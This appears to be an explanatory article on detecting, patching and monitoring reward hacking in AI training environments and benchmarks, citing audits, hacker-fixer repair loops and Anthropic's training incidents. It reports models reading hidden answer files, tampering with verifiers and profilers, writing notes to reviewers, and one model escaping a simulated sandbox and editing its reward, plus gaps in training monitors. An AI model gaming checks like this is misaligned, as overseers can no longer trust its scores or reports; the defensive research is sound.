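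Statisticians can sometimes correct for such differences by weighting. Ecologists use one such method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives more weight to finds that the survey was less likely to include. In principle, a developer could weight the fuzzer's episodes by how much more or less likely the agent is than the fuzzer to play them. But the weights multiply with every action. If the agent chooses an action half of the time and the fuzzer chooses it one time in eight, the weight is 4. For three such actions it is 64, and for 30 it is more than a billion billion, so one episode would outweigh all the others combined. Unless episodes are very short, it is better to sample from the agent itself at intervals and fuzz around what it does.

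The agent's odds can also change abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents typically earned more of the flawed reward and did worse at the real task. In some cases, once capability passed a threshold, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively and its performance on the real task dropped sharply.

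A gradual improvement in skill can produce a jump like this. If an exploit needs 20 precise actions in a row, an agent that gets each one right half of the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 80 percent per action it succeeds about once in 87, and at 95 percent more than once in three. Tests of the 50 percent agent would reveal almost nothing about how often the 95 percent agent succeeds. The experiments by Pan and colleagues concerned flawed rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to exploiting a gap in a wall.

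Recent evidence from language models shows large differences between attackers but no clear thresholds. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, the share of tasks found hackable rose from 22.4 to 57.8 percent with a newer attacker. But more capable models don't always hack more. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a benchmark of text games with planted flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3 percent of the games it played without hacking, the best result of 12 models, and used a planted flaw in 9.5 percent of its attempts. Grok 4.1 Fast won 50.7 percent of the games it played without hacking and used a planted flaw in 28.5 percent of its attempts.

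In the same benchmark, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hidden file with the answer, but once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Most models also hacked more when the game was harder, for example when they had fewer guesses, so an audit on easy settings could miss hacking that occurs on harder ones.

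### Planting flaws to test the searcher

All these estimates of the missing exploits are based on the ones the search has found. A more direct method is to plant some flaws on purpose and measure the searcher's recall, which is the share of them it finds.

Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws in the environment and the fuzzer finds 14 of them, a recall of 70 percent. If the fuzzer also finds 60 kinds of exploit that nobody planted, and those are about as hard to find as the planted flaws, there should be 60 / 0.7, or about 86, unplanted kinds in all. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95 percent interval for recall is about 48 to 86 percent, which puts the total between about 70 and 125. This estimate is about as uncertain as Chao1, but the two methods are worth using together because they can go wrong for different reasons. For example, adaptive bias doesn't affect the count of planted flaws.

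*Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers a ready-made design. Its developers put a layer of software between the player and each game. The layer adds a simulated file system containing the flaws, and checks every action with a function that returns 1 if the action uses a flaw and 0 otherwise. No person or language model has to judge the result. The flaws are of four kinds:

| Planted flaw | Games | Average share of attempts in which models used it |
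|---|---|---|
| A hidden file with the solution | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code, which the player can read | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% |

The developers built these environments to measure models rather than searchers, and the percentages aren't recall, because a model that leaves a flaw alone may have either missed it or noticed it and decided not to use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the version for terminal tasks, puts each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note that indicates they are off limits. The files were equally easy to find under every prompt, but GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of tasks when the prompt didn't mention hacking, in 15.9 percent when it warned against hacking in general terms, and in none when it told the model not to access solutions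 or tests.

To measure recall instead, a developer would have to tell a language-model attacker to look for flaws, then record which ones it reached, whether or not it exploited them. The existing checks would work for fuzzers, which don't refuse to exploit flaws, but random input is unlikely to produce the commands that open a hidden file. A physics simulator needs different planted flaws, such as a wall without collision or a time step that is too long.

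The main weakness of planting flaws is that they may be easier to find than real ones. People tend to plant flaws they can imagine, but the exploits that cause trouble are often ones nobody imagined. Reverting old fixes is probably the best remedy, because it brings back flaws that really occurred. The outdated version of NHL 26 that Fuchs and colleagues searched would have suited such a test.

Real flaws also vary greatly in how hard they are to find. Among the programs with known vulnerabilities that Böhme and Falk used, LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in a network library within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but never found those in a font library and a color-management library. A single recall figure doesn't show these differences, so a developer should plant flaws of varying difficulty and report the results for each level separately. Terminal Bench's planted files also don't detect cheating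 that doesn't involve them, so its developers describe their rates as a lower bound. Likewise, a fuzzer that finds all 20 planted flaws may still miss flaws of other kinds.

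## Patching a flaw and testing the patch

Once developers have recorded an exploit, they can fix the code that allowed it, restrict what the agent can do or submit, penalize the behavior, or retire the task. They then need to check that the exploit no longer works, that honest solutions still work, and that a new search finds no way around the patch.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | In the grid game | When it fits | Main drawback |
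|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | Check both cells before a dash | Developers can find and change the faulty code | The fix may break legitimate play |
| Restrict actions or outputs | Remove the dash | The task doesn't need what the exploit uses | The task may become harder or less realistic |
| Penalize the behavior | Subtract 5 points for reaching T without K | Developers can detect the behavior but can't prevent it | The flaw remains |
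| Retire the task | Delete the map | Nothing the verifier can observe separates real work from fake | Training loses the task |

Fixing the cause is usually best because it also stops variants that nobody has recorded. The StarCraft designers did this when they changed the boundary logic that had handed units to the built-in AI. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with a mix of tasks, reports that models copied finished solutions to coding tasks from a repository's Git history, a build folder and a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all three sources. They also isolated and restored the protected test files so that an agent's edits to them couldn't change its score.

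Restricting an action or resource works best when the task doesn't need it. The grid game can't easily do without the dash, because the intended route would then take 14 single steps and score −4. Network access is often easier to remove. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the researchers blocked GitHub. Blocking downloads also led to a new exploit, in which some agents forged the software packages they couldn't fetch. The forged files weren't part of the submitted patch, so the researchers caught the exploit by applying each patch to a clean copy of the environment and grading it there.

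In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of such measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Protecting the boundary around the grading code helped most, followed by limiting access to files. But *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) argues that limiting an agent's permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways, because the agent wastes time on permissions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a compromise in which the environment blocks the forbidden operation and returns an explicit message, so the agent can continue without that operation.

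Some tasks have no good patch. Zhong and colleagues mention a Terminal Bench task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times with a tool called "shred". From inside the task's container, a shredded file looks exactly like one the agent deleted without overwriting. No change to the verifier can reveal the difference, so the developers would have to rebuild the infrastructure or retire the task.

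### Why a penalty is a weak repair

Suppose the grid game's designers leave the dash as it is and subtract 5 points when an agent reaches the treasure without the key. The three dashes now score 2 and the intended route still scores 3, so the exploit is no longer the best policy. But an agent that hasn't yet found the intended route usually runs out of time and scores −30, so training will still reinforce the 2-point exploit. The penalty would have to exceed 37 points to make the exploit score lower than running out of time.

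Agents can also game the penalty. If the designers penalize only the crossing they recorded, in the top row, the agent can step down, dash right three times and step up again. This avoids the penalty and scores 5, still more than the intended route. If a program could detect every dash through a wall, it could block the move and wouldn't need the penalty.

Penalties make more sense when developers can't change the faulty component, such as a commercial physics engine, or can judge the behavior only after the episode. But the rule that triggers the penalty is also reward code, so they should fuzz it too.

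### From an exploit to a tested patch

1. Minimize the exploit. Delete actions from the recording and keep each deletion that leaves the exploit working.
2. Patch the cause that the shortened version exposes.
3. Replay the exploit on the old and new versions. It should work only on the old one.
4. Replay legitimate solutions, including unusual ones.
5. Search again, starting near the repaired flaw.

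In the grid game, a hasty patch might block any dash over a cell that isn't plain floor. That would stop the exploit but also the intended route, which dashes over the unlocked door. The agent would have to land on the door, which takes an eighth action and lowers the score to 2. Replaying the designers' playthrough would reveal this immediately. A better patch lets a dash pass over any cell the agent could enter. The fuzzer can then try all 496 state-action pairs again.

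Patches often stop the reported failure without fixing its cause. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they revised Terminal-Bench 2.0 into release 2.1. Some proposed task repairs fixed the underlying problem, but others only relaxed a text pattern or accepted a wider range of answers until the failure went away. A patch may also have no useful effect. For example, a check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining errors in Ray's math verifier.

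An exploit may fail on the repaired version because the patch works or because the exploit never ran properly. Replaying it on the old version catches mistakes in the test procedure. In an audit of coding tasks, Rajan found two such mistakes, neither of which produced an error message. Some repair runs had read their target exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 targets were not the exploits Rajan had verified. A separate script dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway.

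The last step matters because a patch that blocks one exploit often leaves others open. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to get high scores on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It could get nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits failed. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

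The benchmarks that remained vulnerable had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grading code in the same process. According to the paper, a code patch can't undo such a design choice. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching and searching reduced the hackable share to below 10 percent, and to zero on two of them.

### The hacker-fixer loop

After their June 2026 audit, in which 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks proved hackable, Zhong and colleagues built a system that automates most of these steps. It gives language models three roles:

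- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
- The fixer edits the verifier to block the hacker's exploit.
- The solver attempts the task honestly. The edit stays only if the solver passes.

The hacker gets three attempts per round, and the loop ends when all three fail or after ten rounds. To find more exploits, Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the verifier's code and had fixers working on different tasks share their repairs to common grading code.

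The tests of the system covered 77 Terminal Bench tasks and KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, hardened the tasks, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked them. The KernelBench figures come from one task, but all 100 tasks in that set use the same verifier.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
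|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Attacks with published exploits as hints | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Legitimate solving | 98% → 0%, then 98% after a correction | 76% → 65% |

Access to the verifier's code clearly helped the hacker. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. On one task, the hacker found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. This trick doesn't strictly require seeing the code, but none of 49 attempts without access used it.

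The KernelBench verifier ended up rejecting every legitimate solution because the researchers had saved compute by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. The task instructions show a standard function for loading custom code, but the reference solution never calls it, so fixers could block that function without failing the check. In one round, a fixer tested the function unprompted and repaired the problem, but the next exchange of shared repairs brought the faulty version back. The researchers then showed the fixer a rejected solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This change relaxed two checks, and attacks still failed.

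### An isolated verifier and three gates

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a stronger version and asked whether weaker models could prepare environments for stronger ones. This version first separates the verifier from the agent. The system runs the reference solution in a disposable container and uses the files it changes to make a list of outputs. For grading, it copies only the listed files from the agent's container into a fresh one with the verifier. An agent can still replace the Python program in its own container, but the verifier no longer runs that copy.

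The hacker then attacks with the verifier's code and the list of outputs in view. If it succeeds, the fixer can change the verifier, the agent's container or the list. A narrower list often helps, because every file that crosses the boundary may carry an exploit. Each proposed patch must pass three gates:

1. **Patch review.** A language model rejects patches that remove meaningful checks, hide the tests or change what counts as finishing the task.
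2. **Replay.** Every known legitimate solution must still pass.
3. **Fresh solve.** A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier must complete the task.

If a patch fails, the fixer receives the reason and tries again. The gates protect honest solutions, and the next round of attacks targets each accepted patch to test whether it fixed the flaw.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks in up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had no part in the hardening, then made three attempts per task under each condition:

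| Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt | Original | Verifier isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate solving | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounted for most of the improvement against attackers who couldn't see the verifier, but it did almost nothing against those who could. Nearly all of the improvement against that second group came from the repair loop. Even so, Opus 5 still beat 71.6 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts when it could read the code.

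A model in training normally can't read the verifier, so the 12.1 percent figure is closer to its situation at the start. But over thousands of graded attempts it can learn a lot about what the verifier accepts, so its eventual success rate could be well above 12 percent. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure this, because they didn't train a model on the hardened tasks. The original rates are also higher than they would be for typical tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack.

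Each part of the design contributed. With the full design, Opus 5's success rate with the code visible was 63.1 percent after hardening. It was 91.2 percent when the hacker couldn't read the verifier during hardening, 86.6 percent when the fixer couldn't change the list of outputs, and 92.8 percent without isolation. Without isolation, attacks based on published exploits also still worked 82 percent of the time.

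The results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without hints, and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent when it could see the code. This matters because generated tasks are a common source of training environments, and there are too many to check by hand.

### One repair or many

An alternative is to collect many exploits first and repair them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated environment and giving them to the fixer for a single repair.

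| Strategy | Attacks without hints | Attacks with code visible | Legitimate solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Single repair with gates | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair without gates | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop after 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

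The full loop also used more compute. Its recorded model calls cost an average of $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repairs, so some of its advantage may come from extra searching. But after two rounds it already did better than the gated single repair against both kinds of attack. Most of the improvement against attacks without hints came in the first five rounds, while the success rate of attacks with the code visible was still falling at the end.

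One KernelBench task shows why a batch of early exploits can't replace later searches. The agent had to write a fast program that averages the numbers in a large table. The hacker used five exploits in turn, each against the version that resulted from the previous repair:

| Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved correct answers with zeros and return zeros | Accept only the solution file |
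| Read the saved correct answers | Run the agent's program before the answers exist |
| Modify the reference program | Give the agent's program fewer permissions |
| Return correct results during checks and zeros during timing | Check the result of every timed run |
| Calculate the result once and return the stored copy | Use new input for every run |

The last exploit was a response to the previous repair. Once the verifier checked every timed result, the hacker needed correct results that took almost no time, and the verifier still used the same input each time. An attacker working only against the original version would have had little reason to try this exploit.

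After the fifth repair, three more attacks failed, and the system labeled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another exploit. The exploit did the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work, so the profiler, which measured GPU time, reported a large speedup. The label therefore means that this hacker failed three times, and a stronger or more persistent one may succeed.

### When a repair doesn't repair

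Language models can write a patch in seconds, but many of their patches are wrong. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each test on the project's own fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the correct fix. Rajan examined six bad tests that a model judge had endorsed, and each contained a bug, such as a wrong import path or a check that reversed the function's documented behavior.

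Running tests on the reference solution removes these failures, but a test that accepts everything would also pass. The test has to fail on the exploit as well. Rajan had a language-model judge decide whether each test would do so, and then ran the tests to check the judge. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge said 92 times that a test blocked its exploit:

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Verdicts |
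|---|---|
| It accepted the reference and rejected the exploit | 31 |
| It rejected the reference | 14 |
| It accepted both | 16 |
| It gave no clear result | 31 |

The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases with a clear result. In the versions that first ran each test on the reference, it was right in 26 of 42. In the version without that step, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The sample of tasks is small, but the errors are too frequent to trust such a judge on its own.

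These failures are easy to detect automatically when a task has a reference solution and a recorded exploit. By November 2026, Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM, the open coding model from the earlier audit. For 290 of them (90 percent), the pipeline produced a test that accepted the reference and rejected the wrong fix. The other 34 remain unrepaired because no test met both conditions. A model can therefore be useful for writing repairs even if many of its attempts fail, as long as a program filters out the failed ones.

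### What repair costs at scale

The maintainers of two large benchmarks have described how they repaired them. Their work covers both exploits and verifiers that reject correct solutions.

For the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours per flagged task. The other repairs would add to that time, though many were simpler changes to grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole suite.

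The engineers were needed partly because the audits raised false alarms in 45 of the 200 tasks. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. The rewrite was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is like a fresh solve by a model, but it uses a person, who is less likely to share the fixer's blind spots.

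Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They don't report how many hours or dollars this took. Language models collected evidence and proposed changes in up to five rounds per run, a program checked that the reference solution still passed, and human maintainers decided what to merge. The reported precision of 57.1 percent and recall of 71.4 percent correspond to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired. Since the workflow had helped choose those 28, it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar benchmark.

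| Repair effort | Tasks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 200 flagged, of 731 | 404 engineer-hours |
| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal Bench | 105 | $153 in model calls |
| Zeng and colleagues, SETA | 155 | $256 in model calls |
| Zeng and colleagues, KernelBench | 53 | $234 in model calls |
| Zhong and colleagues, all experiments | KernelBench and Terminal Bench | About $5,000 in model calls |

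These figures aren't directly comparable, because the amounts for Zeng and colleagues leave out some model calls and the preparation of solutions to replay, while the $5,000 includes the attacks used for evaluation. Even so, automated repair is cheap enough to repeat after every change to an environment, whereas few teams could afford hundreds of hours of expert review each time. It makes sense to automate the attacks and replays and have people review only the disputed cases.

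Expensive repairs can also miss exploits. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 after its release, 23 were hackable. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. These misses aren't very surprising, because the repair concentrated on tests that unfairly rejected correct solutions. Dan and colleagues' engineers did not write new tests, and of the 34 tasks they classified as having insufficient tests, they repaired one and discarded the other 33. Rajan's pipeline produced a confirmed test for each of the 23 hackable tasks.

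### Solutions that a strict patch removes

A verifier that rejects every solution, including correct ones, has no exploits. Patches tend to make verifiers too strict because a successful attack is easy to notice, but nobody notices that a verifier would reject a good solution until someone tries it.

In the June experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the rate of legitimate solutions on Terminal Bench fell by 11 percentage points even though a solver had approved every patch. One task was to debug a logistic regression, a common statistical model. Some attackers had faked the signal that the calculation was finished, so the fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate values with those of a reference. The check stopped the fakes, but it also rejected legitimate solutions that added regularization, a standard way to keep such a model from fitting noise.

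During training, a rejected solution gets the same reward as a failure. Suppose a model solves a task by one method in 40 percent of its attempts and by another method in another 40 percent, and a patch accidentally rejects the second. Training will then favor the first method, even if the second is faster or easier to maintain. The success rate may soon recover, which makes the patch's mistake hard to notice.

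The three gates reduce this problem. When Zeng and colleagues removed all of them, Opus 5's legitimate solve rate ended at 71.2 percent instead of 91.2 percent. Removing only the replay of known solutions lowered it to 87.6 percent, while removing either of the other gates alone did no measurable harm.

Replay covers only known solutions, though. In a task that asks for a command-line image classifier, a patch passed all 11 replays. A fresh solver then wrote a valid program that depended on an extra file, which the patched environment didn't copy to the verifier. The gate rejected the patch, and the fixer added the file to the list of files to copy. Catching this problem was partly luck. If one legitimate solution in 20 uses a particular approach, 11 recorded solutions and one fresh attempt have only a 46 percent chance of including it. Developers can improve the odds by collecting solutions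 from several models and from people, and by keeping unusual solutions even when they duplicate a result.

The maintainers of the two benchmarks disagree about what to do when a test requires something that the instructions don't mention. Dan and colleagues usually add the requirement to the instructions and leave the test alone, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues more often change the test to accept any correct solution, because they think telling the agent what the test expects gives away part of the answer. Their approach can keep a lot of good work from being rejected. On one task that requires a file to run as both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent after they repaired the tests.

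When a test rejects correct solutions because of an arbitrary extra requirement, changing the test to accept them seems preferable for training, since the model would otherwise learn to satisfy a quirk of the test. If users need the requirement, it belongs in the instructions. Loosening a test may also make old exploits work again, so developers should replay all recorded exploits after loosening a test as well as after tightening one.

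## Catching exploits during training, and what a missed flaw costs

An agent in training usually plays far more episodes than the fuzzer did, so it will probably find some exploits that the fuzzer missed. Developers can still limit the damage if they notice these exploits early, but they can't rely on the reward to detect them.

### Reward without progress

The most direct sign of an exploit is a reward that rises while an independent measure of the same task doesn't. In the grid game, developers could plot the average score next to the share of episodes in which the agent fetches the key. If the agent learns to dash through the wall, the score climbs toward 7 and that share falls toward zero.

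For coding tasks, the second measure can be a stricter verifier that grades the same attempts but doesn't affect the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed built this way, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable verifier. A "secure" verifier also grades every attempt, and the researchers measure hacking by the gap between the two verifiers' scores.

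A gap doesn't always mean that the agent is exploiting the intended flaw. Many of EleutherAI's gaps came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed because the vulnerable verifier had too few tests. A gap that is present from the first step and stays constant suggests weak tests, while a growing gap suggests that the agent is learning to use a flaw.

If there is no stricter verifier, developers can test the one they have during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which alter the agent's outputs in controlled ways. Some alterations affect only the formatting, and others damage the content. If the score changes when the formatting does but hardly changes when the content is damaged, recent gains in reward probably don't reflect better work.

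### Sudden jumps

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step when at least half of the attempts are hacks. Its data come from 325 training runs of small Qwen3 language models on coding problems with known loopholes. A higher initial hacking rate didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. Runs with identical settings reached onset at different times, so one clean trial run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

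Their simulator forecasts the onset before a run begins. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. Using data from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight unseen configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of each configuration. The simulator also helped the researchers find an order for the same problems that let training continue 96.6 percent longer before the onset.

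Developers can use a forecast like this to decide when to save checkpoints more often and read more episodes. But it depends on a detector for the hacks, so it can't cover an exploit nobody knows about. An alarm that goes off only once half of all attempts contain the hacks would also come far too late.

In follow-up work, EleutherAI looked for warning signs while hacks were still rare. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and had it write reasoning that led to them. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model, counted how often it went on to exploit the verifier, and weighted each case by how likely the original model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this method's estimate of the hacking rate was about 100,000 times too low. But the estimate's trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that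 later passed a 10 percent rate from those that didn't.

EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. The model learned to hack by fine-tuning on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and the prediction mostly had to distinguish it from models that had seen no exploits.

### New behavior, and people who read it

Developers can also group episodes by features such as length, files touched or programs run, and look for new groups. In the grid game, episodes of three actions would appear as a new group beside those of seven. The survey describes a similar measure for neural networks, the Cluster Separation Index, which flags extreme outliers in a model's internal representations. Someone has to read a few episodes from each new group, because the agent may have found a legitimate strategy.

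A language model's reasoning often reveals the exploit. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints reasoning from OpenAI models in training, including the line "We can circumvent verify to always return true." OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward.

Searching the reasoning for words like "cheat" or "bypass" would miss many of the first hacks, though. Early in EleutherAI's fine-tuning run, 62.5 percent of exploits came with no such word in the reasoning, compared with 16.7 percent later. The early exploits looked accidental, and the deliberate ones came afterwards.

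Reading a small random sample misses rare behavior, just as a short fuzzing run does, so developers need to filter first. After discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the AI company Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Developers could monitor training in the same way, with people reading the worst cases. They should still read some unflagged episodes, because that is the only way to find what the filters miss.

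Model-based monitors can be good at catching exploits but have predictable gaps. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic reports running a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. It caught about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Both look like ordinary work to a reader. A stricter verifier might catch them more easily, which is a reason to use both methods.

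### From an alarm to a repair

| Alarm | First check | Response to a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but the stricter measure doesn't | Read attempts on which the two disagree | Pause the environment and repair the verifier |
| Sudden jump in reward | Compare episodes from before and after it | Roll back to a checkpoint before the jump |
| New group of behavior | Replay an episode in a clean copy | Add a catalogue entry and fuzz around it |
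| A reader or monitor finds something odd | Search other environments for the same behavior | Pause the source, and roll back if the behavior has spread |

Pausing a flawed environment stops it from reinforcing the exploit further, but the agent keeps what it has already learned. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the agent learned the exploit removes the behavior, but also discards all the useful training since then. A rollback makes most sense when the agent shows the behavior in environments that don't have the flaw, because repairing the original environment won't remove the behavior there.

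The first hack someone notices is rarely the first that occurred. If the hacking rate doubles every day and an alarm goes off at 4 percent, the rate was already 0.5 percent three days earlier. Developers should therefore search the stored episodes for earlier hacks before choosing a checkpoint to resume from. They also need to record the exploit and validate a patch before training resumes, or the agent may learn the exploit again.

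*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains that subtracting reward whenever the monitor flags an episode favors hacks that the monitor misses, so a monitor that worked well at the start of training may no longer detect hacks by the end. Anthropic says that it doesn't train directly against its monitors and that the right response to a detected hack is to patch the root cause.

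Hu and colleagues propose a different use for the monitor. They confine what the model learns from flagged episodes to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented both hacks the monitors could detect and hacks they couldn't.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes in unusual detail what happens when flaws get into a large training run. In February, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.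 Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before either habit appeared, and it also changed the environments.

Fuzzing would have helped little here. The disclaimers earned reward because the reward was poorly chosen, and notes to a reviewer look normal in a task that has a reviewer. The problem became obvious only when the notes appeared elsewhere.

Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to hack. By 2026, these tools had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But the company was now producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that misconfigured environments had given some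 reward code access to the model's reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The April risk update reports that this affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the owners of individual environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

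A better search algorithm would not have solved the shortage of reviewers, because it would have given them more flags to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams add 500 environments a week, the automated review flags 10 percent of them, and reviewers can judge 40 flags a week. The backlog grows by 10 a week. If a new fuzzer doubles the number of flagged environments, it grows by 60. Teams can prevent the backlog from harming the model by keeping flagged environments out of training until they are reviewed, but this slows development.

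Human reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If a search catches 90 percent of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, only 72 percent get repaired. A recorded exploit is harder to dismiss than a model's opinion that an environment looks hackable, because the reviewer can replay the exploit and see that it earns reward. Developers could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissal and expects to work more closely with environment owners.

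The account does not include the number of environments, the number of wrongly dismissed flags, or the share of the 10 percent that a model could exploit. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but there was no production training run without those controls for comparison.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments known to be hackable, to see what its controls might be preventing. Monitoring had caught a model hacking in some of them during an actual training run, and reviewers had flagged the rest during quality checks.

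The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly and would take potentially harmful actions to do so. Anthropic tested it in simulations in which another language model simulated the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

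Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that heavy training on hackable environments can produce harmful behavior well beyond the original tasks. A copy trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be an even better comparison, because it would separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the extra training.

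The result fits an earlier Anthropic experiment from November 2025, which thezvi discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack and trained it on real coding environments. When the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. When the training framed hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the wider misbehavior. So the damage seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the hack.

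Attempts to reproduce this outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom report partially reproducing it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and did not become egregiously misaligned.

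### Weak tests that did little harm

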